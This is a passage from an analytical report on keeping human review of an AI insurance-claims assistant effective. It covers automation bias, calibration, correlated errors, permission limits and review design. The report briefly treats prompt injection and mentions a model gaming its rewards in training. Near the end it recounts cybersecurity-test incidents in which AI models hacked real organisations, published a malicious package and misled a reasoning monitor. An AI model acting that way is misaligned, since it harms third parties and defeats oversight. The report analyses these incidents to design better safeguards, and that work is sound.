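For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the experiment closest to the insurer's situation, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Some received recommendations from an AI system that was right about 85% of the time, some from one that was right about 75% of the time, some from a perfect system, and some had no AI. The recruiters knew how accurate their system was and first practised with feedback.

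Recruiters with the 75% system spent longer on each application, followed the recommendations less often and judged candidates more accurately than those with the 85% system. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiters' confidence, and not for the yes-or-no decision to interview. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI, and those with the perfect system did best.

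This is evidence that better advice can reduce people's effort, but it doesn't show that companies should generally prefer worse systems. The recruiters already knew their system's accuracy, so telling the insurer's reviewers the assistant's error rate may not be enough to keep them attentive.

Paying for accuracy may not work either. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) uses the same escaped-error formula and lets the catch rate depend on the reviewer's effort. Suppose an attentive reviewer catches 80% of errors and an inattentive one catches none. If the assistant errs in 4% of decisions, attention raises final accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. At an error rate of 0.1%, the gain is only 0.08 points, so the bonus per point would have to be 40 times larger to reward the same effort. The paper proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people attentive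 grows without limit as the AI improves.

### Fading skills

A reviewer who pays full attention can still miss an error through lack of practice. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms. When automation takes over routine work, operators lose the practice that keeps up their skills, but they must still step in when something unusual happens and they need those skills most.

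The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, which doctors use to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas. Among 1,443 patients examined without AI, the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the 95% confidence interval for this fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

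The study involved real patients, so it is more relevant to work than a laboratory test. But the examinations were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and something else at the centres may have changed. The figures also don't show whether doctors lost skill or got into the habit of waiting for the software's prompt, which they might drop more quickly. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results a "reassuring signal". The evidence so far shows that deskilling is plausible in this work, but not that it always happens.

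*The Institutional Window* (2026) offers a simple model of why a more reliable system could make the problem worse. People gain skill when they work through a case and discover that the AI has failed, and lose a little whenever they let it decide. To keep their skills steady, they must work through at least this share of cases:

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the skill gained from a failure and γ is the skill lost on each case left to the AI. Suppose the insurer's reviewers regain as much skill from one failure as they lose over 50 unexamined claims. They would have to work through 33% of claims if the assistant errs in 4% of them, 50% if it errs in 2%, and 91% if it errs in 0.2%. The exact shares depend on quantities nobody at the insurer has measured. The required share rises as failures become rarer, unless reviewers learn as much from checking a correct decision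 as from finding a wrong one.

### Fluent, long and agreeable answers

The wording of an answer can raise people's confidence in it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran experiments with 301 people in the United States. Each person read explanations that language models gave for their answers to test questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models had assigned to the answers. Participants could not see the models' probabilities.

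People overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers when they saw the models' normal explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express doubt where the model's own probability was low, people's estimates came closer to the model's and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

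Most participants lacked expert knowledge of the harder questions, so they had little to judge by except the explanation. An experienced claims reviewer also has the policy and the invoice. The models were also early ones (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o), and researchers had chosen questions that two of the models answered correctly only about half the time. The effect of length and confident wording might still matter to the insurer, because the assistant gives a reason with every decision. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

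People can also come to trust an AI system because it agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real personal conflict with a model. People rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model that gave them more, and were more willing to use it again. The users who liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update in OpenAI's A/B test reacted similarly. Personal advice is very different from insurance, but a similar problem could arise if reviewers can ask the assistant questions. A reviewer who asks "Doesn't this invoice look suspicious?" may get agreement and mistake it for an independent opinion.

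Showing people more of an AI system's work does not necessarily help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an AI agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another experiment, in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault.

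### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias directly by giving people advice that the researchers know is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong.

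More recent trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

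The physicians who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received altered recommendations in three cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the average loss on those was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. In a later trial with 72 physicians, warning cues beside the recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

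Evidence attached to a wrong answer can make it more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites them. They judged whether the cited texts supported CORA's answer, and could change their own.

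In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control how convincing the citations looked, so the citations may not have caused the difference. Still, a claims assistant that quotes a policy clause with every refusal could have the same effect, especially if the clause is on the right subject but does not justify the refusal.

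Some experiments find little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's prediction in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. In 12 of these, they had adopted the model's error. The total is low partly because the model was wrong only 120 times. The 12 harmful adoptions are a tenth of those errors, a far smaller share than in the mammogram experiment but not negligible.

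None of these experiments gives a catch rate that the insurer could use. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and half the recommendations in the Pakistani trial contained deliberate errors. If rare errors are harder to notice, people at work might catch a smaller share than the participants did. But the physicians in the ChatGPT trial and the CORA study worked on written cases with no patient at risk, and people might take more care when the consequences are real. They might also have colleagues to consult, which the CORA study did not allow.

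### Ignoring correct advice

People can also do harm by trusting an AI system too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of 50 physicians, some of whom could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, but the physicians who could use it had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. That difference could easily be chance.

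*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Language models have improved since then, but people still struggle to improve on what the models can do alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. But they did not reliably outperform the AI alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, where human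 judgement should have been most useful. Seeing the model's two most likely answers made people much more accurate when the model was right, but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong.

In the CORA study, physicians gave more than three times as many wrong answers by ignoring CORA's good advice as by accepting its bad advice. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their correct answer in 17 of 48 cases. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they failed to adopt its answer in 61 of 171. Both rates are about 35%, but the second situation was much more common. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help, while copying all of its answers would have given them 87.5%.

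One cause of disuse is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it gives better results than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015 after experiments in which people avoided algorithms they had seen make mistakes. They later found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if allowed to modify its output even slightly. A claims reviewer who remembers one absurd refusal by the assistant might distrust it for months, but would soon forgive a colleague for the same mistake. Not all disuse comes from aversion, though. A specialist may have good reason to overrule a system on an unusual case, such as knowing facts that the system lacks.

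At the insurer, distrust does harm when reviewers overturn correct decisions, which the escaped-error formula leaves out. A fuller version is

wrong final decisions = errors × (1 − catch rate) + correct decisions × share wrongly overturned

With a 2% error rate, the assistant makes 98,000 correct decisions a month. Suspicious reviewers might catch 80% of its errors but also wrongly overturn 1% of its correct decisions. That leaves 400 missed errors and adds 980, or 1,380 in total. The trusting reviewers, who catch only 40% and never overturn a correct decision, leave 1,200 errors. The totals alone do not show which team does more harm, because overturning a correct refusal costs the insurer money, while overturning a correct approval denies a customer a valid claim.

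Lijo advises people who are unsure about an AI system to trust it too little rather than too much. In Lijo's model, overrating a system's reliability tenfold can lose almost five times as many minutes as underrating it tenfold. But the model assumes that extra checking only takes time and never turns a correct decision into a wrong one. Distrust never makes decisions worse in Dell'Acqua's mathematical model either, because a recruiter who makes an effort is always right. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this excludes cases in which the AI is more accurate than the person. Lijo's advice is sound for reviewers who can reliably recognise a correct decision once they look closely, but the insurer has no records that would show whether its reviewers can.

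## Limiting damage from errors that cannot be removed

Some of the assistant's errors will survive retraining and get past its reviewers. The insurer's engineers can still limit the harm each one does, even if they never find its cause.

David C recommends limiting the damage from prompt injection instead of trying to eliminate it. Prompt injection occurs when text in a document acts as an instruction to the model. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if somebody with few privileges can trick it into using its greater privileges for them. They can usually fix this weakness in an ordinary program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow.

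The same assumption is useful for accidental errors. The insurer can't list every way the assistant might misjudge a claim, but it can list what the assistant can do, such as read files, approve or refuse claims, and order payments. Dykstra writes that delegating action to software turns incomplete understanding into a problem of authority. An organisation can decide what a system may do even if it can't fully predict the system's behaviour.

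### Limits on what the assistant can do

The insurer can start by limiting the assistant's permissions. The assistant needs to read the claim and the customer's policy, but it doesn't need to see other customers' files or change bank details. Without that access, no error or attack can make it leak those files or redirect a payment. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes information from someone should have only that person's privileges. Claimants can't approve their own claims, so under this rule the assistant could only recommend a decision on their claims. The insurer would lose much of the automation it paid for, so it might relax the rule for small claims.

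Tightening permissions also takes work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April 2026. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features.

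Fixed rules outside the model can block particular decisions whatever the model produces. Ordinary code could stop any payment above the policy's limit, or any rejection of a claim as late when the customer filed it within 30 days. Engineers can read and test such code, but it covers only cases that somebody thought of and could state exactly. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested 174 rules for blocking dangerous actions by AI agents, such as deleting a company's database. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections of cases that the rules' developers had used to tune or extend them, but 52.9% in a third collection, which covered cloud computing and other subjects the rules did not target.

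Spending and rate limits cap the total damage before a person steps in. Suppose the assistant decides 3,300 claims a day and normally refuses 330. (All the insurer's figures are illustrative.) A faulty update makes it refuse half the claims, or 1,650. If the insurer allows only 500 refusals a day without extra approval, the other 1,150 wait for a person. The limit would also delay correct refusals after a storm, when claims of every kind increase. It would not catch a steady 33 wrong refusals a day, because they fit easily within the normal number.

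The insurer could make its decisions easier to undo by holding large payments for a day before sending them, and by keeping every refused claim open so that staff can reverse the decision without asking for the papers again. This gives people time to notice a mistake, but honest customers wait longer for large payments. Reversing a refusal also does not undo its consequences, such as a loan the customer took out to repair a roof. Developers save copies of a model during training so that they, too, can undo mistakes. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier copy.

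With a staged release, the insurer gives a new version a small share of the claims first and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Fewer customers suffer from a bad update, but a good one takes longer to reach everyone. Small stages mostly reveal common faults. If a new version makes a serious error on one claim in 1,000, a first stage of 1,000 claims has a 37% chance of containing none. Each stage also has to last long enough for problems to surface. OpenAI's GPT-4o update reached all users within about a day, and the company saw the problem two days later. An insurer may learn of a wrongly refused claim from an appeal that arrives weeks afterwards.

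Finally, the insurer needs a fallback for when it switches the assistant off, such as a short program that approves small, routine claims and sends the rest to staff. Without one, managers may keep a faulty system running because stopping it would stop all payments. The insurer has to maintain and test the fallback even though it rarely uses it, and keep staff in practice at deciding claims. The fallback also needs enough capacity to prevent a backlog. If 3,300 claims arrive each day, but the program can approve only 1,000 and staff can decide only 1,300, the backlog grows by 1,000 claims a day.

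### Handing over doubtful claims

These limits treat easy and doubtful claims alike. The insurer can use its staff better if the assistant hands over the claims it is most likely to get wrong. Let p be the probability that its decision on a claim is wrong, C the cost of a wrong decision, and c the cost of a review. Letting the decision stand costs pC on average. If reviewers never err, a review costs only c, so it is worthwhile when

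p > c/C

With a review cost of $5 and an error cost of $500, the insurer should hand over every claim with an error probability above 1%. Suppose reviewers themselves decide a share e of claims wrongly. A review then costs c + eC on average, and the rule becomes

p > c/C + e

If reviewers err 0.5% of the time, the threshold for review rises to 1.5%. On a claim with a 3% error probability, reviewing the decision costs $7.50 on average, compared with $15 for letting it stand.

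Reviewers' errors matter most for expensive claims. If a wrong decision costs $50,000, c/C falls to 0.01%, but the threshold falls only to 0.51%, because below 0.5% the reviewers would be more likely to err than the assistant. The insurer should measure e on the kind of claims it hands to reviewers, because these are probably harder than average. C also has to include the customer's loss. An insurer that counted only the $50 it spends on handling an appeal would set the threshold at 10.5% and let many more wrong refusals through.

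The basic rule is a version of one that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern recognition systems. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold each case falls on, not its precise probability. But the estimates still have to put the case on the correct side. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are significantly wrong.

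A model's confidence is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 1% of the decisions to which it gives a 1% chance of error should be wrong. Suppose the assistant gives 20,000 claims a month an error probability of 0.5%, but is wrong on 3% of them. Under the rule, it would hand over none of these claims, although reviewing them would save an average of $7.50 each, or $150,000 a month. An assistant with too little confidence would fill the reviewers' time with claims it had decided correctly.

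Recent models can be badly calibrated on difficult work. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it solved only 9, or 10%.

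The study shows that a model can rank cases usefully even when its probabilities are far too high. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. Predicting whether you can solve an open problem is very different from judging a decision you have just made about a burst pipe, so the size of the error here is weak evidence of how overconfident a model would be about insurance decisions.

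On ordinary questions, the results vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It graded them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. The two best models scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random among the four options and reports 25% confidence each time. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

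The insurer can therefore group past claims by the assistant's stated confidence, have specialists decide a sample from each group again, and apply the threshold to the measured error rates rather than to the stated confidence. This can still miss the handwriting fault. If the assistant refuses the affected claims with high confidence, those errors will barely raise the error rate of a group that consists mostly of correct decisions.

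### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose the insurer wants a 99% guarantee. It takes 999 past claims with known correct decisions and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the assistant gave to the correct decision. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 990th. Say this is 0.8. For each new claim, the method keeps every decision to which the assistant gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the assistant gives "approve" 0.9 and "refuse" 0.1, only "approve" remains and the insurer can act on it. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, both remain and the claim goes to a person.

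The method guarantees that the set will contain the correct decision for at least 99% of new claims on average, but the error rate among automatic decisions can be higher than 1%. Suppose the method keeps both decisions for half of the claims. Those sets always contain the correct one, so all the failures are in the other half. If 1% of all sets fail, 2% of the automatic decisions could be wrong, which is above the 1.5% threshold for handing claims over.

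An average can also hide poor results for some customers. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) notes that the sets may contain the right answer much less often in hard cases, and that a guarantee for every individual case is impossible in general. If 95% of claims have typed invoices and the method succeeds on 99.9% of those, it could succeed on only 82% of claims with handwritten invoices and still reach 99% overall. The insurer could calibrate the method separately for handwritten invoices, but somebody would first have to think of checking them as a group.

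The guarantee also assumes that new claims and their scores resemble those used for calibration. The scores can change even if the claims do not. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated eight small language models for 90% coverage, meaning that the set should contain the right answer 90% of the time. They then changed only the temperature and the numerical precision of the parameters, which operators often reduce to save memory. For one combination of settings on a difficult test, coverage was 90.2% when the models had been calibrated with those settings. When they had been calibrated with other settings, coverage averaged 63.9% and was 50.8% in the worst case.

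The effect differed between models and tests, and in some cases coverage rose. But the insurer's provider could change such settings to cut costs without changing the model or telling anyone. The insurer could calibrate for every combination of settings that the provider might use and keep the most cautious threshold, though this would send more claims to staff.

### Checks that miss the same errors

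Organisations often use several safeguards in a row, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them miss an attack is the product of their miss rates. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1%. But if the second check misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 5%.

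Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If two checks have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checks each miss 10% of errors, the probability that both miss the same error is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.44 raises this probability to about 5%. With perfect correlation it is 10%, because the second check catches nothing that the first missed.

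Yang's measurements come close to this example. Besides the fixed rules, Yang tested language models as judges that read each proposed action and decided whether to block it. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if they had failed independently. The fixed rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, about what independence predicts. Yang cautions that this does not prove the rules and the judges are independent, and nobody in the study was trying to evade them. The result still suggests that the insurer would gain more from adding a different kind of check than from adding a second language model, provided the rules suit its claims.

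Other studies have found shared errors across many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas picking among the wrong answers at random would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

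Adding more models helps little when they tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.391. The nine votes were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, by the standard formula k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) with k = 9. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be matters of interpretation, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed.

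That doubt applies less to mathematics problems. Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 of them in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models had predicted. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Any method that picks one of the models' answers, such as voting, will be wrong on these problems.

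A common remedy is to pair models from different developers. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, this lowered the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the models' judgements were read in another way, the share was slightly higher for mixed pairs. Two inaccurate models will both be wrong fairly often even if their errors are independent, so a less accurate checker from another company may be no better than a more accurate one from the same company.

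Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both accept the pair share an error. The insurer could ask two models whether a policy covers a burst pipe and, separately, whether it excludes one. Counting the cases in which both models answer yes to both questions would give a minimum number of shared errors. It would miss cases in which both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

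### Tests wrongly connected to the internet

Different kinds of safeguards can also fail together if they depend on the same assumption, as happened in a series of security tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of how well Claude models could hack. Each model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The paper reports that a misconfiguration had left the test machines with internet access, and that neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew. Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

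In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but that could not undo what had already happened. By then, 15 real systems had run the package, and the model had used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

Several safeguards had depended on the belief that the tests were sealed off:

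- The prompts told the models they had no internet access and set no limits on where to search, so the models had a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.
- The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, because the company wanted to measure their full ability and considered this safe in a contained test.
- For most tests, automated reviews covered only a sample of the records, after the fact.

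Once the isolation failed, nothing else was in place to stop the models. Anthropic concluded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

The false belief explains only part of what the models did. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it revised this view in September after further experiments. When it reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames reckless pursuit of the task and a bias towards reading evidence in ways that justified continuing. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

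Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. These would have caught the other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same mistake. In tests, the company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour.

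Anthropic now asks testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, state which systems are off limits, and monitor the tests live. It wants prompts to use the wording "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. These measures delayed work, because Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models while it introduced them and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

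The insurer's safeguards could have a similar hidden dependence. Suppose the payment limit, fraud check and human reviewers all use the claim amount that one scanning program reads from the invoice. If the program misses a decimal point and reads $1,500.00 as $150,000, the fraud check may compare the wrong figure with other wrong figures from the same program. If it reads $15,000 as $1,500, the claim passes under the payment limit and the customer receives a tenth of the money. A check that obtains the amount separately, such as by asking the claimant to type it in, would expose both mistakes. The insurer can find such dependences by listing what each safeguard assumes, making one assumption false in a trial, and counting how many safeguards still work.

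## Designing human review that catches errors

If an AI system misreads the amount on a scanned invoice, a reviewer who sees only that amount will approve the wrong payment, however carefully they read. They could catch the mistake by checking the invoice. Reviewers therefore need information that the AI system did not supply. They also need time, skill, the authority to overrule the system and a reason to use that authority.

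### What a claims reviewer needs

Suppose the insurer's reviewers see the assistant's summary, the scanned amount and the reason for the decision, while the original papers are in another program. They can tell whether the reason follows from the summary, but not whether the summary is true. The insurer could show the invoice beside the scanned amount and let reviewers phone the garage. (All the insurer's figures and arrangements are illustrative.)

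Time is often the scarcest of the five. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, told the *Financial Times* that human overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Green*. If the assistant refuses 10,000 claims a month, 1,000 of them wrongly, the insurer could divide its reviewers' time in several ways:

| What staff review | Claims a month | Time for each | Full-time staff | Share that are wrong refusals |
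|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 100,000 | 40 seconds | 7 | 1% |
| Every decision | 100,000 | 10 minutes | 111 | 1% |
| Refusals only | 10,000 | 10 minutes | 11 | 10% |

Properly reviewing every refusal would take four more people than hurriedly reviewing everything. One in ten of the files reviewed would contain a wrong refusal, instead of one in a hundred, which should help because people tend to miss rare errors. The insurer would then rely on the fraud check and the payment limit to control wrong approvals, which is easier to accept because those mostly cost the insurer its own money.

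The insurer could check the reviewers' skill by giving each of them a few claims a week without the assistant's decision. This would also keep them in practice and start the record of human error rates that the insurer never kept.

The reviewers have formal authority to overturn any decision. But if overturning a refusal takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, while upholding it takes one click, few reviewers will overturn refusals on a busy day. They have even less reason to do so if managers judge them by files per hour. Fear of blame may only teach them to document their decisions better. The insurer could instead count the wrong refusals each reviewer catches, once a specialist has confirmed them, and give that number as much weight as speed.

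### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who see that the assistant refused a claim before judging the claim themselves may only look for reasons to agree, whereas those who have already decided to approve it will notice the disagreement.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI system's advice. One design made people decide for themselves first, another made them wait for the advice, and the third made them ask for it. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company that chooses its review software by staff preference could therefore pick the version that catches the fewest errors.

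Deciding first doesn't always make a difference. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues did better with AI in either order.

The insurer could miss far fewer wrong refusals if reviewers decided claims without seeing the assistant's reasons. Suppose they decide all 10,000 refused claims this way and get 3% wrong. The insurer would have to mix in some approved claims so that reviewers couldn't tell which ones the assistant had refused. If the reviewers' errors were independent of the assistant's, both would be wrong on only 30 claims (10,000 × 0.1 × 0.03). With a correlation of 0.2, because both find the same claims hard, the number rises to about 130, compared with the 400 wrong refusals missed when reviewers catch 60%. But the reviewers would disagree with the assistant on more than 1,000 claims a month, and somebody would have to settle those correctly.

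### Showing uncertainty and giving explanations

Showing reviewers where the system is uncertain takes less of their time, because it directs attention to some claims without slowing down the rest. The experiments with reworded explanations and with warning cues suggest that this can work. But if the assistant refuses claims with handwritten invoices with high confidence, a confidence label would steer reviewers away from the claims they need to examine. The insurer should measure the catch rate separately for errors the assistant made with high confidence.

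Explaining an AI's recommendations does not reliably help people catch its errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people work on three tasks with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

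*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) suggests why explanations reduce over-reliance in some studies but not others. In its five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Their over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to check, and how much they could earn by being right. An explanation is most useful when checking it takes much less work than solving the problem.

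A paragraph of fluent reasoning about a refusal fails this test, because a reviewer has to read the whole file to know whether the reasoning is true. A reviewer could more quickly check a display that puts the relevant policy clause beside the disputed line of the invoice. But citations did not stop physicians in the CORA study from following wrong answers, so the insurer would need to test whether reviewers using the display catch wrong refusals.

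### Planted errors, samples and second readers

Airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons among the real X-rays of luggage, to keep screeners alert and measure how many they find. The insurer could similarly insert fictional wrong refusals among the real refusals its reviewers check. Wolfe and colleagues had already shown that people often miss rare targets. In 2007 they found that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. The practice also made people readier to report a target, which usually means more false alarms. At the insurer, a false alarm would be a correct refusal that a reviewer overturns.

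With about 100 planted errors, the insurer could measure a 60% catch rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. That is enough to judge the team but not to rank 11 reviewers who each saw nine of them. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high. Old mistakes with the names and amounts changed are probably the best errors to plant. The software must stop any planted refusal before it reaches a customer.

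Sampling avoids this problem because it uses real errors. Suppose reviewers overturn 600 of the 1,000 wrong refusals and uphold the other 9,400 refusals, 400 of them wrongly. If specialists reviewed a sample of 500 upheld refusals, they would find about 21 errors, and the insurer could estimate that reviewers had missed between 230 and 570 in total. At ten minutes per refusal, this would take 83 hours. Sampling corrects few of the errors, but it can reveal that reviewers who do well on planted errors are missing real ones.

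A second reader can catch errors that the first missed if they notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of scientific papers. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper only 3.4% of the time. The figure was 5.1% for a human and an AI reviewer, and 20.9% for two AI reviewers. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct.

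These figures support pairing a person with an AI check rather than using two AI checks. The benefit is probably smaller for claims, because a long paper has many different weaknesses to find, whereas a claim usually has one right decision. The second reader also has to decide without seeing the first reader's decision, which would otherwise influence them just as the assistant's does. Each reader may also take less care if they know somebody else will check.

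### Approving an AI agent's actions

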